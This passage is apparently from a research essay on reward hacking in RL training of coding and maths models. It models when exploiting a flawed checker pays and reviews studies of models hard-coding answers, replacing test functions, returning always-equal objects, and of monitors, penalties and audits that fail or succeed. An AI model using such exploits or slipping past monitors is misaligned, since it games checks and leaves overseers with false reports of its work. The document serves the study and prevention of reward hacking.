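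On HumanEval the models mainly hard-coded the visible answers, even though their training had rewarded a different exploit, editing the test file. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. The percentages may overstate how much this disposition grew. They measure hacks as a share of all programs that pass the visible tests, so they also rise if training on the puzzles makes the models worse at honest programming.

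The shares were lower on LeetCode problems, at 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though those problems are harder. So a model that tends to cheat won't necessarily cheat most on the hardest tasks.

How widely such a tendency spreads also depends on the model family. EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments suggest that the mixture model's κ is larger for GPT-OSS than for Qwen3, which rarely used new types of exploit without being asked.

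### Whether exploitable tasks are also the hard ones

The worked example assumes that the exploit works on more of the hard tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, offers some evidence on whether that is realistic, from an audit of 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. For each task, a language model tried to write a patch that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Rajan called a task hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs.

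The fraction of tasks on which an exploit works depends heavily on the model. When shown part of the reference fix, Claude Sonnet 4 found a wrong patch that passed on 22% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one on 58%. Without seeing any of the fix, Sonnet 5.5 found one on 32%. Like difficulty, this fraction depends on both the model and the tasks, so it can grow as a model improves.

The tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack tended to be easier than the rest. Across 134 systems submitted to the benchmark, the average pass rate was 63.5% on the hackable tasks and 25.7% on the others. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, the gap was still 29 percentage points.

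Most of the gap seems to arise because a task can count as hackable only if the attacker passes its tests, and tests that are easy to pass with a wrong patch are often easy to pass with a right one. Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 of the 49 tasks in its first run, and 28 of those were hackable. Hackable tasks had a modestly higher pass rate than the other tasks the attacker could pass, but the difference was statistically significant only after Rajan pooled three attacker runs.

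If training sets look like this, the exploit in the worked example should work more often on easy tasks than on hard ones. Suppose it works on half of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones. Exploiting only the hard tasks then earns 0.575 on average, barely more than the 0.566 from honest solving. Only a very small incentive to exploit the hard tasks remains, because exploiting them earns 0.05 and solving them honestly earns 0.02. However, the audit is small, and its attacks were wrong patches, which have to pass each task's own tests. An exploit that disables the test runner would work on easy and hard tasks alike.

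This makes comparisons across difficulty easy to misread. If researchers measure difficulty by pass rate, false passes make hackable tasks look easy. If the exploit works on a larger share of tasks in one difficulty group than another, the amount of hacking will also differ, even if the model is equally willing to cheat on every task. With the original numbers, a model that uses the exploit wherever it works would hack 5% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. Attempts to cheat can also vary with difficulty. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that coding models searched for leaked solutions mostly on harder tasks, even where there were none to find.

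The same caution applies to figures from real training. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run on a mixture of environments. In one environment, models could recover the target code from leftover copies and caches, and they did so in 12.3% of all attempts and 42.8% of rewarded attempts. Attempts that used a leak were therefore rewarded about 5.3 times as often as the others. But that ratio need not equal e divided by h on any one task, because the leaks may have been easier to find on some tasks than on others.

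### The same exploits on easy and hard problems

A fair test of the effect of difficulty keeps the exploits the same and changes only the problems. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) came close to this with mathematics problems. Its checkers were language models that compare an answer with a reference and sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct almost never produces such answers on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included 14 kinds of them.

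They then trained the same starting models against the same judges on two pools of problems, one hard and one easy. Before fine-tuning, the model had succeeded on about 17% of attempts in the hard pool and 76% in the easy pool. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

When several exploits competed, the first to take hold was the one with the highest initial pass frequency, w·e, in all 12 main runs where any took hold. The exploit with the highest judge acceptance rate, which corresponds to e, took hold first in only six of those runs. In further runs with two planted exploits, the one that took hold first was sometimes replaced by the other if the judge accepted the other more often. Success per attempt therefore mattered more than pass frequency for which exploit lasted.

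Lyu and colleagues attribute the effect of difficulty to the size of the update, since GRPO gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The threshold h = e could also explain some of the runs. One judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. Both rates are well above the honest success rate on the hard pool but below the 76% on the easy pool, where training should have favoured honest solving anyway. The most lenient judge accepted one kind of answer 90% of the time, so that exploit had a slightly higher expected reward than honest solving even on easy problems. The runs lasted 300 steps, which may have been too short for the exploit to become more common there.

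## Mixed attempts, costs and penalties

A coding agent that can run the checker doesn't have to choose between solving the task and exploiting the checker. It can write an honest program, run the tests, and turn to the exploit only if the program fails. If the exploit works as often after a failure as at any other time, this agent passes with probability

$$h + (1-h)\,e.$$

Honest solving alone passes with probability h, so falling back on the exploit adds (1 − h)e to the probability of passing. With e = 0.9, the gain is 0.18 on a task with h = 0.8 and 0.855 on one with h = 0.05. The gain grows as tasks get harder, but it is positive whenever h is below 1. At h = 0.95, where honest solving alone passes more often than the exploit alone, the fallback still adds 0.045.

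Suppose the model exploits with probability v after a failure, and a single logit controls v. The gradient for that logit is v(1 − v)(1 − h)e, which is never negative, so no task lowers v as long as trying the exploit after a failure doesn't reduce the reward. In the two-strategy model, easy tasks do lower the probability of exploiting, and their effect can outweigh that of the hard tasks. In the earlier example of an exploit that works on only some tasks, exploiting everywhere earned much less than honest solving. Exploiting only after a failure earns 0.72, as much as the model would earn if it knew in advance exactly which tasks have the flaw.

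The fallback agent's honest attempt also raises its pass rate by h(1 − e) over that of an agent that exploits straight away. This gain is only 0.005 at h = 0.05 and e = 0.9, and it is zero if the exploit always works. On hard tasks, the reward therefore gives the agent little reason to keep trying honestly first.

### Honest programs with an exploit attached

The same formula applies to a single program that contains both a serious solution and a replacement for the test function. In the LeetCode environment, such a program passes if either the real tests or its own tests accept it. The replacement lets the program pass even if the solution is wrong, and the model doesn't need to see a test result before adding it.

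Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, continued training Qwen3-4B in this environment from a point where 24% of its programs were hacks, meaning wrong programs that passed by defining their own tests. They trained it for 40 more steps without any countermeasure. In the last ten steps, 98% of programs defined their own tests. Hacks made up 53% of all programs, and the 37% that solved the problem all defined their own tests too.

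Li and colleagues also tested models from three runs in which a countermeasure had failed. They used new problems, sorted by how often the model had solved them at the start of these runs.

| Problems | Programs that replace the tests | Correct programs | Hacks | Wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 98.6% | 97.5% | 1.9% | 75% |
| Hardest third | 94.0% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 80% |

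Hacks were about 17 times as common on the hardest problems, although the models replaced the tests slightly less often there. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is nearly the same in both rows. Hacks therefore became more common mainly because more of the solutions were wrong, as the formula implies when e is constant. The models replaced the tests almost everywhere, so counting only the hacks could give the false impression that they cheat mostly on hard problems.

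### The cost of length

Developers sometimes reduce a model's reward for long answers. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per thousand tokens, an honest attempt takes 40,000 tokens and an exploit takes 2,000. The penalty is then 0.20 for the honest attempt and 0.01 for the exploit. With e = 0.9, the exploit's expected reward is 0.89, compared with 0.80 for an honest attempt that always passes.

Honest solving has the higher expected reward only if h exceeds e by more than the difference in token charges. Here h would have to exceed 1.09, which is impossible. The same is true at any rate above about 0.0026 per thousand tokens. If an easy task needs only 4,000 tokens of honest work, the threshold at the original rate is 0.91. Charging for length therefore reduces the expected reward of honest solving most on tasks that need long reasoning, which are often the hard ones.

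The charge can also make it better to skip the honest attempt in the fallback strategy. Before its own charge, trying honestly first gains the agent at most 0.11, by avoiding the exploit's 10% failure rate and 0.01 charge. The charge for the honest attempt is 0.20, so the agent does better by exploiting immediately.

Exploits tend to need less reasoning than honest solutions. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with planted loopholes, then cut off their reasoning early and forced them to answer. The models that had learned a loophole could often earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stopped reasoning when the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". But in a mathematics experiment, reasoning length changed in much the same way during training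 whether or not the model learned to exploit the loophole. A model can therefore keep writing reasoning that its exploit doesn't need, at least when it isn't penalized for length.

No experiment here varies both the penalty and the task difficulty, but Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) note in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that some earlier researchers used length penalties to get models to hack.

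### Partial credit

A checker can also reward a program for the share of tests it passes. Let m be the average share that a failed honest program passes. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then

$$h + (1-h)\,m.$$

With h = 0.05 and m = 0.4, partial credit raises the expected reward of honest solving from 0.05 to 0.43. It would add only 0.08 at h = 0.8, because fewer attempts fail. On the hard task, honest solving now beats an exploit that works 40% of the time, but not one that works 90% of the time. The exploit also adds less as a fallback if the agent has to give up its partial credit to submit it. With e = 0.9, the gain is (1 − h)(e − m) = 0.475 instead of 0.855.

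How much this helps on the hardest tasks depends on m, which probably falls as tasks get harder. Partial credit can also reward exploits that would otherwise fail. A program that hard-codes three visible answers out of ten tests earns 0.3 every time, while an all-or-nothing checker would give it 0. A program that always returns "false" earns about 0.5 if half of the correct answers are "false".

Wong and colleagues tried more finely graded rewards in the LeetCode environment, but the results were unclear. The environment gives half a point of partial credit for code that compiles, but this does little to help honest solving because exploits usually earn it too.

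### The comparison with a penalty

A developer can run a monitor, which is a program or a second model that looks for exploits. Suppose the monitor flags 30% of exploit attempts, whether or not they pass, and never flags an honest one. If a flagged attempt loses its reward and costs 1, the exploit's expected reward falls from 0.9 to

$$0.7 \times 0.9 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.33.$$

The threshold for h also falls to 0.33, so honest solving has the higher expected reward on every task the model solves more than a third of the time.

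Screening is a milder response that leaves flagged attempts out of the update. The exploits that remain still pass 90% of the time, so the threshold doesn't move. If the monitor flags a fraction d of exploits and the algorithm computes its baseline from the remaining attempts, the average push on the exploit's logit becomes

$$w(1-w)(e-h)\,\frac{1-d}{1-wd}.$$

For a rare exploit and d = 0.3, the push is about 30% weaker but has the same direction.

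| Response to a flagged exploit | Threshold for h |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Leave it out of the update | 0.90 |
| Remove its reward | 0.63 |
| Remove its reward and charge 1 | 0.33 |

Even the strongest response in the table fails on a task with h = 0.05, because the exploit's expected reward is still 0.33. When h is close to zero, honest attempts earn almost nothing, so any exploit with a positive expected reward beats them. To reduce the exploit's expected reward to zero, the developer would have to raise the charge to 2.1 or the share of exploits flagged to about 47%.

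For the fallback agent, this stricter condition applies at every level of difficulty, because the agent considers the exploit only after the honest attempt has failed and earned nothing. The penalty reduces the exploit's gain from 0.18 to 0.066 at h = 0.8, and from 0.855 to 0.31 at h = 0.05, but both gains are still positive.

### Monitors in the LeetCode environment

Wong and colleagues tested penalties and screening against an exploit that Qwen3-4B finds without help, replacing the `run_tests()` function. They trained the model for 400 steps with ten random seeds per setting. They classed a run as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers or if the rate of correct answers fell below half its initial value. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as hacking.

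The experiments used two realistic monitors: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a much larger language model that judged the programs. Most runs still ended up hacking when the flagged programs were penalised. Screening with the probe still left some runs hacking, and screening with the judge brought no benefit.

The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. Penalising detected exploits can favour undetected ones, but when a monitor's errors are random, there is no particular kind of exploit it consistently misses and the model can switch to.

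Expected rewards help explain the results with simulated monitors. A passing program earned 3.5 points and one that only compiled earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3 points and a 90% accurate monitor, an exploit that always passes earns 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that trying to solve the problem earns about 1.25, based on a success rate of about 35% when hacking begins. This matches 3 × 0.35 + 0.5 − 0.3, where the last term is the average loss from wrongly penalising one honest attempt in ten.

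Under the same assumptions, a monitor with accuracy α puts the threshold at

$$h = 2(1-\alpha).$$

The break-even solve rate is 0.2 for a 90% accurate monitor, 0.6 for a 70% accurate one, and 1 for a coin toss, the same as with no monitor. So even with the 90% accurate monitor, the exploit has the higher expected reward on problems that the model solves less than a fifth of the time. A 3-point penalty only cancels the reward for passing, so a caught exploit still earns 0.5, as much as an honest program that fails without being flagged.

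With the realistic monitors, penalties of half that size didn't reduce hacking. Larger ones worked better, but when the penalty rose with the monitor's score and had twice the normal weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving mostly wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues also varied difficulty directly, by replacing some hard problems with easier ones. On the standard training set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, every unmonitored run hacked. On an easier set of the same size, where it initially solved 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Monitored runs showed the same trend. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set hardly changed the results. A nearly perfect exploit has a higher expected reward than honest solving on both sets, so fixed success rates can't explain why some runs never hacked. The explanation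 could be that the model got better at honest solving during training.

### Removing the reward or charging for the exploit

Li and colleagues compared the two responses without detection errors by running the real tests on every program that passed. In one version, a caught hack earned 0.5 points, the same as an ordinary failure. In the other, it earned −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it. The table shows the last ten of 40 steps. All runs started from a model that hacked 24% of the time.

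| Seed | Hacks, reward removed | Programs that replace the tests, reward removed | Hacks, charged | Programs that replace the tests, charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1% | 43.0% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 15.1% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the reward for hacks produced very different results across seeds, even though the check caught every hack. Two features of the training help explain this. First, a correct program that also replaces the tests keeps its full reward, so the model can keep learning to replace them. Second, if four of sixteen programs pass and all four are hacks, removing their reward makes all sixteen scores equal, so GRPO makes no update. With the penalty, the hacks' advantage changes from about +1.7 to −1.7, and the update moves the model away from them.

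Checking every pass can take a lot of resources, so Li and colleagues also tried checking only a third of them, with the same penalty. When they chose groups of attempts at random, hacks made up 36% to 52% of programs in the last ten steps, depending on the seed. This failure fits the penalty formula, under which a hack with a one-in-three chance of being checked earns about 1.5 points on average, while an honest failure earns 0.5. Random checks would have to cover more than half of the passes for hacking to earn less on average than an honest failure.

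When they instead checked the groups with the fewest passes first, hacks fell below 0.2% in all three seeds, with about half as many checks. An undetected hack has its largest advantage in those groups, so each check there prevents more reinforcement. This supports the idea that problems with few passes contribute most to the growth of hacking. But the method failed in both runs in which they checked only a tenth of the passes, and worked in both in which they checked a fifth.

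Leaving the exploit's reward in place can also undo a correction. On the digit-replacement task, the audit-based correction by Moya and colleagues ended up working just as well without the step that protects the growth of the pass rate (98.4% correct). Li and colleagues adapted this method to Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzles with editable tests. They ran it once with the protective step, where hacks rose to 65%, and once without it, where hacks ended at 15%.

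### How large a penalty has to be

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the penalty in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems with a prompt that allowed it to print the expected outputs of the example inputs, because the model rarely did so otherwise. Each attempt earned 1 if it passed, minus λ times a monitor's rating of it from 0 to 1. Some training problems had a wrong expected answer in the tests, so an honest program could not pass. The table gives averages over 16 runs on other problems, whose tests were correct.

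| Penalty weight λ | Reward for a passing exploit with a monitor score of 1 | Share of passes that cheat | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% | 27% |

At a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, even a fully detected exploit earned more than an honest failure, and the penalty had almost no effect on cheating. At λ = 1, the two earned the same reward. When Jiang and colleagues continued some of the λ = 1 runs for another 240 steps, cheating fell to zero.

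Khalifa and colleagues used penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on Countdown-Code, so a detected exploit still earned between 0.25 and 0.75, while an honest failure earned nothing. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones worked better.

The difference in honest ability can explain why a penalty of 0.5 worked on the puzzles but not on the programming problems. An exploit still earned 0.5 after the penalty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could learn to solve well over half of the puzzles, so honest solving could earn more than that on average. On the programming problems, honest passes made up only about 30% of attempts even under strong penalties, so exploiting earned more.

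## What updates select and what a model chooses

The equations so far can hold for a model that never compares its chance of solving a task with its chance of fooling the checker. Comparing h with e gives the average direction of the updates. But people who say that a hard task gives a model an incentive to exploit often mean that the model judges the task too hard for it, expects the exploit to pass, and decides to use it.

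Selection by updates takes many attempts and changes the model's parameters. A deliberate choice happens within one attempt, while the parameters stay the same. A simple rule for a model that chooses is to exploit whenever

$$\hat e - c > \hat h,$$

where ĥ and ê are the model's own estimates of the two success rates and c is its reluctance to cheat. If c is zero and the estimates are accurate, the threshold is h = e again, but here it determines what the model does on this task today. In the derivation for training, it determined how the model's habits would change. With ê = 0.9 and c = 0.6, the model works honestly wherever it expects to succeed more than 30% of the time and cheats on everything harder.

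Selection can also act on the rule itself. Under a flawed checker, a reluctant model gets less reward than it could whenever it solves honestly when exploiting the checker would score higher, so updates would tend to reduce c.

Selection and choice differ most on exploits that training has never rewarded. Selection strengthens only what the model has already sampled, so under selection alone, a model facing a new hard task with a new flaw should either try an old exploit or attempt the task honestly. A model that chooses could look for a new exploit and use it the first time it sees the task. It could also cheat on tasks it would have solved honestly, if it underestimates its own ability.

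### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that pursue reward. One example is a robot that earns reward for putting trash in a can. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that pressing a button delivers the reward, it has no particular motive to press it. Thoughts about obtaining reward played no part in its earlier successes, so training never strengthened them.

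Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that optimise for it. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

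Turner also points out that some theorems guarantee a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but their conditions don't hold for real agents, which never try most actions. For example, people don't become addicted to drugs they have never taken. Learning in the two-strategy model also depends on exploration, because the gradient is zero when w is zero.

None of this implies that coding models will be honest. Turner's argument concerns the "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A model that adds an empty `run_tests()` to its programs may do so from habit, much as the robot reaches for trash, and Turner's account explains how it would acquire the habit. One exploit in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a model reliably prefers reward.

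### Replies to Turner

Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of their environment, and says that the essay doesn't analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model. This omission matters here because the robot starts without any thoughts about reward, while a language model has been trained on text about tests, graders and cheating. It can produce reasoning about what the tests don't check, and if the attempt then passes, the update strengthens that reasoning along with the code.

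Another common reply is that a trained network can work differently from the algorithm that trained it. Updates that only reinforce rewarded actions can produce a network that responds to its prospects of reward. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward, and the rewarded button changes from time to time. A network whose input doesn't include its past rewards learns to press one button and needs retraining after every change. If the input does include them, the same kind of update can train the network to switch buttons after a few failures, and it will still do so after its parameters are frozen.

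Whether training produces such a network depends on what else would earn the same reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), a computation within a model gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Training could therefore select a drive to obtain reward, a long-term goal that leads the model to seek reward in training so that it can act on the goal later, or a patchwork of narrow drives, such as one for passing tests and another for scoring well with a reward model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment.

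The 2025 essay gives a reason to expect general motives. In a new environment, a patchwork of narrow drives may include none that fits, while a model that works out what the grader rewards can do well immediately. Training then strengthens that way of thinking. But narrow habits are faster to execute and may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, gives a toy model of this competition. Its equations have the same form as those of the two-strategy model, but reasoning about how to obtain reward replaces the exploit, and both success rates can improve. In simulations where such reasoning started with an advantage and carried over well between environments, it became dominant once there were enough different environments. It needed more environments when it was rarer at first.

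Suppose, in the earlier equations for the race between skill and the exploit, that each task needs its own skill, which starts at h = 0.05. Reasoning about the checker depends on one shared tendency and passes 90% of the time on every task. Every task strengthens this tendency, while practice on one task improves only that task's skill. If the model initially reasons about the checker once in 10,000 attempts, honest skill wins easily on a single task, but reasoning about the checker wins with more than about 500 tasks. If the initial rate is once in 1,000 attempts, about 50 tasks are enough.

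This calculation is biased towards reasoning about the checker, because honest programming skill also carries over from one problem to another. *Physics of RL* also simplifies heavily, for example by classing every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and it reports no experiments that test its equations. It does show how selection could favour a general method of finding exploits even when each particular exploit is too rare to spread.

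### From accidental to deliberate exploits

In EleutherAI's study of rare exploits, most early exploits came from reasoning with no exploit-related words, while most later ones came from reasoning that had at least one. The first such word also moved earlier, from a median of 74% of the way through the reasoning at checkpoint 15 to 41% at checkpoint 44. Even then, the model typically spent a good part of its reasoning on other things before turning to the exploit.

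This model learned from examples, not through reinforcement, so it may simply have imitated a deliberate style. Imitation is a weaker explanation for a second model in the same study, which EleutherAI trained on exploits with no reasoning attached and then let reason before answering. It exploited the checker in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed that it intended to. Training on the exploits alone apparently also brought out reasoning that led to them.

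Beigi, Jin and Huang (*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, 2026) looked for a similar change during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competitive programming problems with a checker that had three flaws. One let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything the tests check it against. The prompt didn't mention the flaws. To measure whether the programs worked, they used a complete test suite that didn't affect the reward.

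At each checkpoint, the researchers asked the model whether each solution in a fixed set was correct, whether the checker would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the answers. The scores for these three abilities crossed the researchers' threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, respectively. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

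The scores also helped predict hacking. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high combined score averaged a 37% hack rate twenty steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

However, the model developed these abilities after its first hack, though before it hacked frequently. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model already returns the always-equal object at step 40 and treats this as a correct solution. At step 80 it is unsure. At step 140 it recognises that the program doesn't sort the list, predicts that the tests will accept it anyway, and submits it. Across a fixed set of hacks, the share the model defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200. So the model may first have found the exploit by mistake, and reward for that mistake may have helped it learn what the checker accepts.

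Beigi and colleagues then changed the reward partway through training without telling the model. When they fixed two of the three flaws, hacking shifted to the remaining one, and the model's explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before the exploit became more common. When they rewarded only working programs, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. After 80 steps they restored the flawed checker, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps.

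Hacking may have returned quickly because the model had kept both the ability and the tendency to cheat. But selection alone might also explain the speed, because the model was still hacking 3% of the time. In the two-strategy model with fixed success rates, climbing from 3% to 25% takes about a seventh as long as climbing from 0.4% to 25%. The actual rebound was about 7.5 times as fast as the first rise, so selection would account for it if the initial hack rate was near 0.4%.

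The best evidence that the model uses this knowledge comes from an intervention on its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Beigi and colleagues identified directions in these activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing these directions cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without a checker fell only from 61% to 59%. Ordinary failures also became more common, so the intervention didn't turn hacks into working programs.

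A model using the fallback strategy writes a program, judges it to be wrong and then adds an exploit. It has to recognize that the finished program is wrong, but it doesn't have to estimate its chance of solving the task in advance. This strategy can increase expected reward even where h is above e. The rule with ĥ and ê requires the model to predict its own success before it starts, which Beigi and colleagues didn't measure.

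### What evaluations of finished models can show

Evaluations often find more exploitation on harder tasks, which seems to support the incentive argument. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models text games and a simulated file system containing the solution and the game's faulty source code. They made Wordle harder by cutting guesses from six to two, and two other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffles. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. In Thaman's tool-use benchmark, the hack rate rose from 13.9% on standard tasks to 22.3% on hard variants for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

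Both studies tested finished models, so no updates took place. They measured something close to w on different tasks. The threshold h = e concerns whether further training would raise or lower w, which a single measurement can't show. A model could exploit the checker on 22% of hard tasks while training was steadily reducing that rate. In some games, Roth and colleagues compared win rates with and without a hack, and reading the solution file reliably raised them. But those runs didn't vary the difficulty, so they don't show where h falls below e. Outsiders also don't know what rewards most of these models received in training.

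A fixed habit can also produce more hacking on harder tasks. If a model exploits the checker after 10% of its failures, whatever the task, it will exploit 2% of tasks with h = 0.8 and 9.5% of tasks with h = 0.05. Training may instead have taught the model separate tendencies for easy and hard tasks, without the model estimating its chances of solving them.

Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to exploit the checker. The median honest run on Thaman's hard variants took nearly twice as many tool calls as on standard tasks. If a model has the same small chance of starting an exploit at every call, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate should rise from 13.9% to about 25%, which is above the measured 22.3%. For OpenAI's o1, the same calculation gives 12.6%, close to the measured 12.4%. The calculation explains much less of the increase for models that rarely cheat. GPT-4o's rate should have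 risen from 0.9% to 1.7% but reached 4.1%, and a model that never cheats on standard tasks should never cheat on hard ones. The medians are a crude guide to the length of each model's runs, but they show that much of the increase could occur without models responding to difficulty itself.

Some of the models' reasoning looks like choice. In a Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the system files after noting that "a direct deduction seems unlikely with only one guess remaining". In Thaman's benchmark, one model decided to change the number of iterations in a speed test because this was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". Both come close to comparing ĥ with ê. But written reasoning can rationalise a habit or leave things out. When Beigi and colleagues asked their model directly, it recognised exploits that it hadn't mentioned in its reasoning.

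*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts and classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The agents often submitted results that they recognised as invalid. Simple misunderstanding can't explain those submissions, but habit could, since an agent can recognise an exploit as invalid and still use it.

Roth and colleagues also found a change in behaviour that updates can't explain. They had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games. Models often took several games to start cheating, and once they had cheated, they almost always cheated again. The models' parameters never changed, so they must have learned from the text of the earlier games. They may have chosen a method that had worked, or just continued the pattern in that text.

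### Experiments that would separate selection from choice

An experiment would have to change a model's beliefs about its chances of success without changing its parameters, and include an exploit that its training never rewarded. Researchers could train a model with one exploit that works everywhere, then freeze the parameters, remove that exploit and introduce an unrelated one. They would then tell the model, at random, that it usually solves either 5% or 95% of such problems. Both groups would get the same problems, with the same length and actual success rate. To exclude the fallback strategy, the researchers would count only exploits that the model starts before any honest attempt has failed.

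| Test with frozen parameters | A habit left by selection | A deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|
| The checker has a new flaw | The model tries the old exploit or works honestly | The model may find and use the new flaw |
| The stated chance of solving the task falls | No change | More exploitation |
| The stated chance that the exploit works falls | No change | Less exploitation |

The model would have to believe what it is told, which the researchers could check by asking it to predict its own success. Even clear evidence that the model chooses by comparing its chances wouldn't refute Turner. It might compare them because it wants the user to see a passing test, or because it is imitating a programmer under pressure, without caring about reward itself.

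Testing whether training favors different strategies on each side of the threshold h = e requires actual updates. Researchers could fix an exploit's success rate at 50% and start several copies of a model with the same exploit attempt rate. Each copy would receive tasks with a different honest success rate, such as 30%, 45%, 55% or 70%. A lottery like the one Bottman and Oblomkov used would hold those rates constant. If the two-strategy model is right, the exploit attempt rate, averaged across many seeds, should rise in copies whose honest success rate is below 50% and fall in those where it is above 50%. The prompts would have to look the same in every copy and give no hint of either success rate, so that deliberate choice doesn't affect the result.
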